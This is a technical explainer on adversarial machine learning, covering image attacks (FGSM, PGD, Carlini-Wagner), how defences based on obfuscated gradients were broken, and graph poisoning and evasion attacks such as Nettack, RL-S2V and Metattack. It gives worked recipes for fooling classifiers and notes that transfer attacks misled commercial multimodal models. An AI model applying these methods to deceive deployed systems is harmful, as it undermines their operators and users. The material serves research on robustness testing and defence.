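# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks, point-cloud classifiers and reading-comprehension systems

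## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what images make easy

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model err without changing the right answer. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, trace the idea to work in the 2000s on simple classifiers such as spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found such perturbations for deep neural networks that classify images, and most of the methods in use today come from research on images. Other researchers then extended these methods to graphs (items joined by links), point clouds (sets of points in space, usually sampled from the surfaces of objects) and systems that answer questions about a passage of text.

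In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. They raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees the same panda in the new picture, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

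Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using weighted sums, which make up most of a neural network's computation. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum moves by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.03. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a much fainter pattern chosen by an attacker.

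### The general problem

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the change and $f$ for the model. The loss $L$ is the number that training pushes down. It is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The attacker pushes the loss up instead:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

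The limit $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. In this form, the attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and lowers the loss for $t$.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for the size of the change, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use:

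$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}$$

An $L_\infty$ limit lets the attacker change every number in the input, but none by more than $\epsilon$. An $L_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, so a large change to one number leaves less room to change the others. An $L_0$ limit caps how many numbers change, but not by how much. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white has size 1 under all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 under $L_\infty$, 2.8 under $L_2$ and 784 under $L_0$. Carlini and Wagner conceded that none of the three matches human perception perfectly, and they used them largely because earlier attacks and defences had.

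### Two recipes for computing an attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a fixed budget and looks for the most damaging change within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers. The attacker begins at a random point within the budget around $x$ and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every pixel then moves a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. If the result lies outside the budget, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed point, which for $L_\infty$ just means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Then the cycle repeats:

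$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}L(f(x^{k}),y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare points with higher loss that gradients fail to find.

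Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack fixes the outcome, a particular wrong label $t$, and searches for the smallest change that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_p+c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

The $Z$ values are the logits, the raw scores for each class before the model turns them into probabilities. The attack loss $g$ is positive while another class scores higher than $t$, and zero or negative otherwise. The constant $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attacker wants $t$ to have. The weight $c$ balances the attack loss against the distance term. If $c$ is too small, the distance term dominates and the image barely changes; if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a binary search over $c$, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient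 steps each.

They also compared seven candidate attack losses. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed worst, and the best candidates did about three times as well. Cross-entropy does poorly because its gradient is tiny near the original image and large near the adversarial one, so no single value of $c$ works throughout the search.

An attacker can easily adapt the Carlini-Wagner form by replacing $\|\delta\|_p$ with any other distance that has a usable gradient, as attackers of point clouds do. $L_0$ has no usable gradient, so Carlini and Wagner handled it by running their $L_2$ attack, freezing the pixels that mattered least, and repeating until they could freeze no more.

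### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

Both recipes, as described so far, are evasion attacks: the model has finished training, and the attacker changes only what goes into it. In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the data before training. This is a harder computation, because every candidate change leads to a different trained model. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write it as one optimisation nested inside another. With $\tilde{D}$ for the altered data and $\theta$ for the model's parameters:

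$$\max_{\tilde{D}}\;L_{\text{attack}}(f_{\theta^*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta,\tilde{D})$$

To follow the gradient here, the attacker has to trace how a change in the data would have altered the whole course of training.

Computing a gradient also requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Black-box attackers commonly train a surrogate model, attack it with full access, and hope that the result also works on the real model. This is called a transfer attack, and it works surprisingly often. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on publicly available image encoders and found that the altered pictures also misled commercial systems such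 as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a transfer attack is usually weaker than a direct one, so using it to test a defence can make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Defences, and how to test them

The share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack and budget is its adversarial accuracy. The most dependable way to raise it has been adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues framed this as a contest between two optimisations:

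$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Throughout training, the trainer repeatedly runs PGD against the current model, then updates the parameters so that the model better predicts the correct labels of the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 per colour value. Networks trained at the same budget against a weaker attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method, showed no resistance to PGD.

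Transfer attacks can make the same network look more robust than it is. Its accuracy was 50.0% when Mądry and colleagues computed a seven-step PGD attack on the network itself, and 64.2% when they computed the attack on a separately trained copy. When they used a copy trained only on clean images, accuracy was 86.0%, close to its accuracy without an attack.

Progress since then has been slow. In Bunzel's (2026) survey, *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the same budget. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. Even in the best-studied case, then, the most robust model gets about a quarter of the test images wrong under attack.

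All these figures come from attacks, which can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a better attack may always turn up. Mujkanovic and colleagues contrast these upper bounds with the lower bounds given by certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction.

The history of image defences shows why this distinction matters. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the attacker had no useful gradient to follow to find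 them. Some of the seven cleaned the image with a step that has no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attackers can work around each of these. If a cleaning step returns nearly the same image, for instance, the attacker can run it as normal but ignore it when computing the gradient, and if the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. The attacks reduced six of the seven defences to 9% accuracy or less and partly broke the seventh, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy. Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, but many of those attacks were weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen newer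 defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

### What images make easy

All of this leans on three properties of images that are easy to overlook. One is the fixed grid. Pixel 500 of the altered picture corresponds to pixel 500 of the original, so the attacker can subtract one picture from the other and measure the difference. Another is that brightness is close to continuous, so a small step along the gradient lands on another valid picture. (Strictly, an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignored this during the search and rounded at the end, and where rounding spoiled an attack a short further search repaired it.)

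The last property is that a small enough change does not alter the correct label. The budget guarantees that the altered panda is still a panda, so nobody has to check. This holds only while the budget is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. Even a model that is robust within a small budget may classify pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built around its own disagreements, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance.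 The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

Images have a fixed grid, continuous values and labels that survive small changes, but graphs, point clouds and text each lack at least one of these. A graph with named nodes has a kind of grid, since a table with one row and one column per node can record which nodes link to which. But a link is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a small amount, and it is far from obvious that adding a few links leaves a node's correct label unchanged. Point clouds have continuous coordinates, and a slightly dented chair is still a chair, but they have no grid. The points come in no particular order and their number can vary, so it is unclear which point to subtract from which when comparing two clouds. Text lacks all three properties, because words are discrete, inserting one shifts all the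 words after it, and a single "not" can reverse the answer.

### The three kinds of victim

The usual victim among graph models is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its typical task is node classification: the model sees one graph, knows the labels of a few nodes and has to predict the rest. In the Cora dataset the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the links are 5,429 citations, each paper comes with a list of the words it contains, and the model must sort the papers into seven classes from 20 labelled examples of each. One layer of the network computes

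$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big)$$

where row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ describes node $i$, $\tilde{A}$ is the table of links with every node also linked to itself, $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links in that table, $W^{(l)}$ holds the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. In words, each node's new description is a weighted average over itself and its neighbours, passed through a small trained transformation. Node $j$ enters node $i$'s average with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is the number of links counting the self-link. Two such layers, the usual number, let a prediction depend on everything within two steps. The averaging helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class, and it helps a lot: in a comparison in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional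 Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.56 for a two-layer network that ignored the links. It also gives an attacker leverage. A Cora paper has about four links on average, so one false citation between two such papers gives a stranger about a sixth of the weight in the average. And because the labelled and unlabelled nodes sit in the same graph, someone who changes links before training is poisoning the training data too.

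For point clouds the standard victim is PointNet, which Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed to take in raw points without first converting them to a grid. A cloud of $n$ points can arrive in $n!$ different orders, and the answer must be the same for all of them. PointNet achieves this by passing every point separately through the same small network $h$, which turns its three coordinates into a list of $K$ features, and then keeping only the largest value of each feature across all the points:

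$$u=\max_{i=1,\dots,n}h(x_i)$$

This step is max-pooling, and since a maximum does not depend on order, neither does $u$. A further network $\gamma$ turns $u$ into a class. On ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of man-made objects in 40 categories, PointNet classified 89.2% of the test objects correctly. At most $K$ points, which Qi and colleagues call the critical point set, supply all the maxima, and removing the rest would not change the output. Qi and colleagues expected this to make PointNet robust, because random damage is unlikely to matter much. But an attacker can deliberately change $u$ by moving a critical point or by adding a point whose value for some feature exceeds the current maximum.

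Reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a passage supplied with it. The main testing ground in the early work was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. It holds more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. A typical system of the period therefore did not compose an answer. It gave each word in the passage one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last, and returned the best-scoring stretch. Because such a stretch can be partly right, researchers score it with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that the system predicted):

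$$F_1=100\cdot\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If the correct answer is "March 1932" and the system returns "19 March 1932", precision is two thirds, recall is 1 and the score is 80. When several people have supplied reference answers, the system's answer is scored against the one it matches best. The system's overall score is the average over all questions. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so an attacker can compute gradients here too, but a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

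## Nettack: misclassifying one node by changing a few links

Nettack is an algorithm that makes a graph neural network misclassify one chosen node by changing a few links or node features. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced it when nobody knew whether a graph makes a model easier or harder to fool. Averaging over neighbours might dilute the effect of a false link, but it might also spread that effect to nodes the attacker never changed.

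### Targets, attackers and the budget

Changing one node in a graph can alter a model's prediction for another, whereas an attacker on an image classifier changes the image being classified. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguished the target node, whose predicted class the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. The attacker can change only the features of attacker nodes and links with an attacker node on at least one end. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In their conference talk, Zügner and colleagues gave the example of a website owner who rewrites the site's content or buys followers. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, so the attacker must act through other nodes, for instance by hijacking the accounts of the target's friends.

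Write $A_{uv}=1$ if nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked and 0 if they are not. Write $X_{ui}=1$ if node $u$ has feature $i$, which in a citation graph usually means that paper $u$ contains word $i$. With primes for the altered graph, the budget is

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

The condition $u<v$ makes each link count once. The budget $\Delta$ is an $L_0$ limit, in which adding or removing a word counts the same as adding or removing a link. In their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues set $\Delta=d+2$, where $d$ is the target's number of links, because nodes with many links are harder to attack. This is generous, since an attacker can make six changes to a paper with four citations, enough to remove all four and add two false ones.

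### Two nested optimisations

Since the model trains on the same graph that holds the nodes it has to classify, an evasion attack may not last: an owner who retrains the model on the altered graph may get the correct prediction back. Zügner and colleagues wanted attacks that survive retraining. That makes this a poisoning problem, with the training of the model nested inside the search for the altered graph:

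$$\max_{A',X'}\;\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\;\ln Z^*_{v,c}-\ln Z^*_{v,c_{\text{old}}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z^*=f_{\theta^*}(A',X'),\;\;\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;A',X')$$

Here $v$ is the target node, $c_{\text{old}}$ is its class before the attack, and $Z^*_{v,c}$ is the probability that the retrained model assigns to class $c$ for $v$. If the difference of logarithms is positive, the model assigns a wrong class a higher probability than $c_{\text{old}}$.

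Solving this exactly is infeasible because each candidate graph would need its own training run, and there are too many candidates. In a graph of 2,810 nodes, a direct attacker allowed six changes can choose among about $7\times10^{17}$ sets of links, not counting changes to words.

### What counts as unnoticeable

Nobody can spot changes by eye in a graph with thousands of nodes, so Zügner and colleagues instead required the altered graph to keep two statistical properties of the original.

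One is the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law: the share of nodes with $x$ links is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Zügner and colleagues estimated the exponent with a known approximation,

$$\alpha_G\approx1+|\mathcal{D}_G|\Big[\sum_{d_i\in\mathcal{D}_G}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\Big]^{-1}$$

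where $\mathcal{D}_G$ lists the degrees in graph $G$ that are at least $d_{\min}$. They then compared two explanations of the data. Under the first, a single power law produced the degrees of both the original graph $G$ and the altered graph $G'$. Under the second, each graph has a power law of its own. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood, which is higher the better a fitted curve explains the degrees, the test statistic is

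$$\Lambda=-2\,\ell(\mathcal{D}_{\text{combined}})+2\big(\ell(\mathcal{D}_{G})+\ell(\mathcal{D}_{G'})\big)$$

A value near zero means that one curve fits both graphs about as well as a separate curve for each. For large samples, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and statisticians would normally call the two graphs different if it exceeded 3.84. Two samples from the same power law exceed that value only 5% of the time, so the usual threshold would allow a lot of tampering. Zügner and colleagues allowed a change only if $\Lambda$ stayed below about 0.004, a value that two such samples would exceed 95% of the time.

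This is less strict than it sounds, because the altered graph is the original with a few links changed, so nearly all its degrees stay the same. Still, the test did constrain the attack. When Zügner and colleagues switched it off, $\Lambda$ kept growing as the changes accumulated. But the test covers only the overall degree distribution, not whether the target's correct label is still correct after the changes.

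The other property concerns features. An attacker could keep the overall word counts the same and still put together two words that never appear together, which a reader might notice at once. Removing words creates no new combinations, so Nettack allows it freely. To decide which words it may add to node $u$, it uses a network of words in which two words are joined if they occur together in at least one node of the original graph. Let $S_u$ be the words that $u$ started with, $d_j$ the number of words joined to word $j$, and $E_{ij}=1$ if words $i$ and $j$ are joined. The attack may add word $i$ if

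$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\sigma$$

The left side is the chance of landing on word $i$ after picking one of the paper's words at random and then stepping to a random word joined to it. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the highest value any word could reach. Suppose a paper contains two words, "Bayesian", which is joined to 10 others, and "paper", which is joined to 1,000. The highest possible value is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.001)=0.0505$, so the threshold is about 0.025. "Inference", joined only to "Bayesian", scores 0.05 and passes, while a word joined only to "paper" scores 0.0005 and fails. A link to "paper" is weak evidence that a word belongs in this abstract, because "paper" goes with almost anything.

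With the test on, the words that Nettack most often changed in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "Bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they included "efforts" and "david", the second of which had never occurred in that class before.

### The simpler model and the search

To get rid of the inner optimisation, Zügner and colleagues attacked a simplified model. With $\hat{A}=\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ for the table of averaging weights, a two-layer GCN computes

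$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\sigma(\hat{A}XW^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\big)$$

where the softmax turns the scores for the classes into probabilities. Without the non-linear function $\sigma$, the two tables of trained weights multiply into a single table $W$, which leaves

$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$$

This is the surrogate model. The attacker trains it once, on the clean graph, and then holds $W$ fixed. The product $XW$ gives every node a score for each class based only on its own words, and the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ shows how much each node within two steps contributes to the target's final scores. The softmax does not affect which class comes first, so the attacker can drop it as well and maximise the lead of the best wrong class:

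$$L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

Nettack lists every link and every word it could add or remove without failing a test. It computes $L_s$ for each change, makes the one with the highest value, and repeats the process on the new graph until it has used up the budget. Because this greedy search evaluates changes one at a time and never undoes them, it can miss two changes that work only in combination.

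Fixing $W$ is risky because the real model will retrain on the altered graph and end up with different parameters. But the attack changes only a handful of the thousands of links, and the approximation worked well enough in the experiments. Zügner and Günnemann's later attack on whole graphs, Metattack, instead computes gradients through the training process.

The search would still be slow if scoring each candidate link meant multiplying large tables again. It doesn't, because every entry of $\hat{A}^2$ is a short sum:

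$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_v}}\sum_{k}\frac{\tilde{a}_{uk}\,\tilde{a}_{kv}}{\tilde{d}_k}$$

Here $\tilde{a}_{uk}$ is the entry of $\tilde{A}$ for nodes $u$ and $k$, and $\tilde{d}_k$ again counts the self-link. Adding or cutting the link between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only the degrees of $m$ and $n$. Only the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ in the sum can change, so the program replaces those two terms and corrects the factor in front. The work per entry does not depend on the size of the graph.

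Updating incrementally also speeds up the degree test. The log-likelihood depends only on the number of degrees in the list and the sum of their logarithms, so changing one link means replacing two logarithms. Word changes are even easier to evaluate. If $c$ is the leading wrong class, adding word $i$ to node $u$ changes its lead by exactly $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}})$. Since the co-occurrence test depends only on the original graph, the program can work out the permitted words once, at the start.

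### An example with three nodes

An invented example shows what the search does. Suppose a one-layer model gives each node the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. It predicts class A if the average is positive and class B if it is negative. The target scores $+0.4$ and has two neighbours, which score $+1$ and $+0.1$. The average is $1.5/3=0.5$, so the model predicts class A. Many other nodes in the graph score $-1$. The attacker may change two links and wants to make the target's average as low as possible.

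| Possible change | Average after the first change | Average after the second change |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a node scoring −1 | **0.125** | −0.10 |
| Cut the link to the +1 neighbour | 0.25 | **−0.17** |
| Cut the link to the +0.1 neighbour | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The greedy search first adds a link to a $-1$ node, which lowers the average to $0.5/4=0.125$. It then cuts the link to the $+1$ neighbour, which lowers the average to $-0.5/3\approx-0.17$ and flips the prediction to class B.

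The second step also shows why Nettack tries out each change instead of following a gradient as PGD does with pixels. A gradient measures the effect of making a link slightly stronger or weaker, and the attacker has to extrapolate from that to adding or removing a whole link. Extrapolating from 0.125 gives an average of about $-0.16$ for adding a second link to a $-1$ node and $-0.09$ for cutting the link to the +1 neighbour, so a gradient attack would add the link. The true values are $-0.10$ and $-0.17$, so cutting is better. Zügner and colleagues plotted cases from their data in which the gradient even had the wrong sign.

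The same two changes do little to a well-connected node. A target with twenty neighbours that average +0.5, one of which scores +1, starts with an average of $10.4/21\approx0.50$. Linking it to a $-1$ node lowers this to $9.4/22\approx0.43$, and then cutting the +1 neighbour lowers it to $8.4/21=0.40$, still well above zero. An attacker who only adds links would need eleven nodes scoring $-1$ to bring the average below zero. A budget of $d+2$ allows 22 changes here, so this node could be misclassified too.

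### What the attack achieved

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on three graphs. Cora-ML (2,810 nodes) and Citeseer (2,110 nodes) consist of scientific papers linked by citations. PolBlogs consists of 1,222 American political blogs with 16,714 links and no node features. They repeated the experiment on five random splits of the nodes. In each split, 20% of the nodes were labelled, half for training and half only for deciding when to stop training. From the unlabelled nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly, they chose 40 targets: the ten where the correct class had the largest lead over the next class, the ten where that lead was smallest, and 20 at random. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that this choice may under-represent nodes with many links. In the influencer attacks, the attacker controlled five random neighbours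 of the target.

For comparison, Zügner and colleagues ran two simpler direct attacks. One linked the target to random nodes of other classes, and the other was the fast gradient sign method, adapted so that links stay either present or absent. The victims were a GCN, a related model called Column Network, and DeepWalk, which learns a description of each node from the links alone, without labels. Nettack had no access to any of these models, so all its attacks were transferred from the surrogate. After each attack, the researchers retrained the victim on the altered graph. The table, from their conference poster, gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN and DeepWalk still classified correctly.

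| Attack | Cora-ML: GCN | Cora-ML: DeepWalk | Citeseer: GCN | Citeseer: DeepWalk | PolBlogs: GCN | PolBlogs: DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Gradient sign | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

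The direct attack worked almost every time. Against a GCN on the citation graphs, however, Nettack's exact scoring did only slightly better than the cruder gradient method. The gap was much wider on PolBlogs, where the gradient method did slightly worse than random links. The attack was less effective against Column Network than against the other two models, but the share of targets it classified correctly on Cora-ML still fell from 0.82 to 0.17.

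Influencer attacks are clearly harder. They barely had an effect on PolBlogs, probably because blogs there have 27 links on average, so five neighbours have little influence.

Nettack often needed less than its full budget. On Cora-ML, it took about three changes on average to flip the surrogate's prediction when it could alter both links and words, and changes to links did more damage than changes to words. Targets with many links were only slightly harder to misclassify, since the attack had a larger budget for them. The share classified correctly fell from 0.878 to 0.003 for targets with one to five links, and from 1.0 to 0.05 for those with more than 100.

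The results so far assume that the attacker can see the entire graph. To test how much this matters, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of the Cora graph, expanding outwards from the target, and trained the surrogate on that part alone. They then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it. Direct attacks still did serious damage when Nettack had access to only 10% of the graph, although they needed more changes. Influencer attacks needed access to about 75% of the graph.

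In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) later ran Nettack on 1,000 randomly chosen targets in Cora. They changed only links and used a smaller budget, equal to the target's degree. The GCN's accuracy on these targets fell from 83.5% to 2.4%. Models that differ more from the surrogate remained more accurate, with 17.6% for GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and 27.2% for GraphSAGE. Li and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE is more robust because it keeps a node's own description separate from what the neighbours contribute, so a false link corrupts only part of the input.

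They also used their own measure of how visible the changes were, based on the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Nettack altered that tendency less than the two gradient attacks they compared it with, which suggests that the degree test also helps preserve a property it doesn't check directly.

Nettack scaled poorly to large graphs. A direct attack took 1.2 seconds per target on Cora and 40 seconds on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers. Nettack could not run on a Reddit graph with 233,000 nodes and 11.7 million links. Li and colleagues' attack considers only the target's two-step neighbourhood and a few nodes from the most likely wrong class. It took 0.02 seconds on PubMed and 12 seconds on Reddit, and did about as much damage as Nettack on the graphs where both could run. Researchers still use Nettack as a standard test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware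 Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), for instance, applies it to language models that take a graph as part of their input.

### An attack learned by trial and error

At about the same time, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li et al., 2018) introduced RL-S2V, an attack that needs neither a surrogate nor gradients. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. RL-S2V adds or removes one link at a time. After its last allowed change, it receives a reward of +1 if the victim's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, so it needs only the victim's predicted label. A graph with $N$ nodes has on the order of $N^2$ possible links, too many to compare at every step. RL-S2V therefore picks the two ends of a link one after the other, which leaves about $2N$ options. It scores the nodes with its own small graph network, which lets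 it apply what it learned on some graphs to others.

Dai and colleagues tested RL-S2V on models that classified random graphs by whether they had one, two or three separate pieces. A simple program can count the pieces exactly, so the researchers could restrict attacks to changes that left the correct answer the same. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V cut one model's accuracy from 97.5% to 58.7%, while a gradient attack with full access to the model cut it to 70.5%. When RL-S2V attacked new graphs without querying the model, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 58.0%.

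For node classification, Dai and colleagues set a far tighter budget than Nettack's. The attacker could delete only one link, within two steps of the target, and the victim, a GCN, did not retrain. RL-S2V reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.2%, close to the 70.7% reached by trying every permitted deletion. On a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, where the GCN had to spot abnormal transactions, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.4%. Dai and colleagues noted that changing two links would reduce accuracy on the small citation graphs to 60% or lower. They did not allow this because papers in these graphs have so few links that a second change might also alter the correct label.

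## Metattack: poisoning a whole graph before training

Nettack changes one prediction at a time, but an attacker who wants to make a classifier useless has to lower its accuracy across the whole graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presented the first poisoning attack that does this, now known as Metattack. The attacker sees every node's features and links and the training labels, but knows nothing about the victim model. The number of links the attacker can add or remove is limited to a share of the graph's links. On Cora-ML, a 5% limit allows 399 changes. No node may lose all its links, and the altered graph must pass Nettack's test on the degree distribution.

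### Links as hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the size of the training steps. Researchers can tune one with gradients by differentiating the final loss through the whole training computation. Zügner and Günnemann treated the table of links $A$ as a hyperparameter and tuned it to make the trained model worse.

Suppose training takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, each of the form $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A)$. Every step uses $A$, so the final parameters $\theta_T$ depend on $A$ too. With $L_{\text{atk}}$ for the loss that the attacker wants to raise, its full derivative, called the meta-gradient, is

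$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA},\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A)$$

The term $\partial L_{\text{atk}}/\partial A$ measures how a link affects a trained model's predictions, and an evasion attack needs only this term. The rest of the meta-gradient measures how the link would have changed the training.

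An invented example shows how much a link's effect on training can matter. A model predicts $\theta x$, where $x$ is a node's average feature over itself and its neighbours. It starts at $\theta=0$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on a training node with $x=1$ and correct answer 1, using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-1)^2$. That moves $\theta$ to 0.5. A distant test node also has $x=1$ and correct answer 1, so its loss is 0.125. Now the attacker links the training node to another node with feature $-1$. The training node's average drops to 0, so the step leaves $\theta$ at 0 and the test node's loss rises to 0.5, although nothing near the test node has changed. The gradient of the test loss with respect to this link is zero if $\theta$ is held fixed, but the meta-gradient, which includes the link's effect on $\theta$, is 0.5.

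To pick a change, Metattack scores every pair of nodes:

$$S(u,v)=(1-2a_{uv})\,\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{da_{uv}}$$

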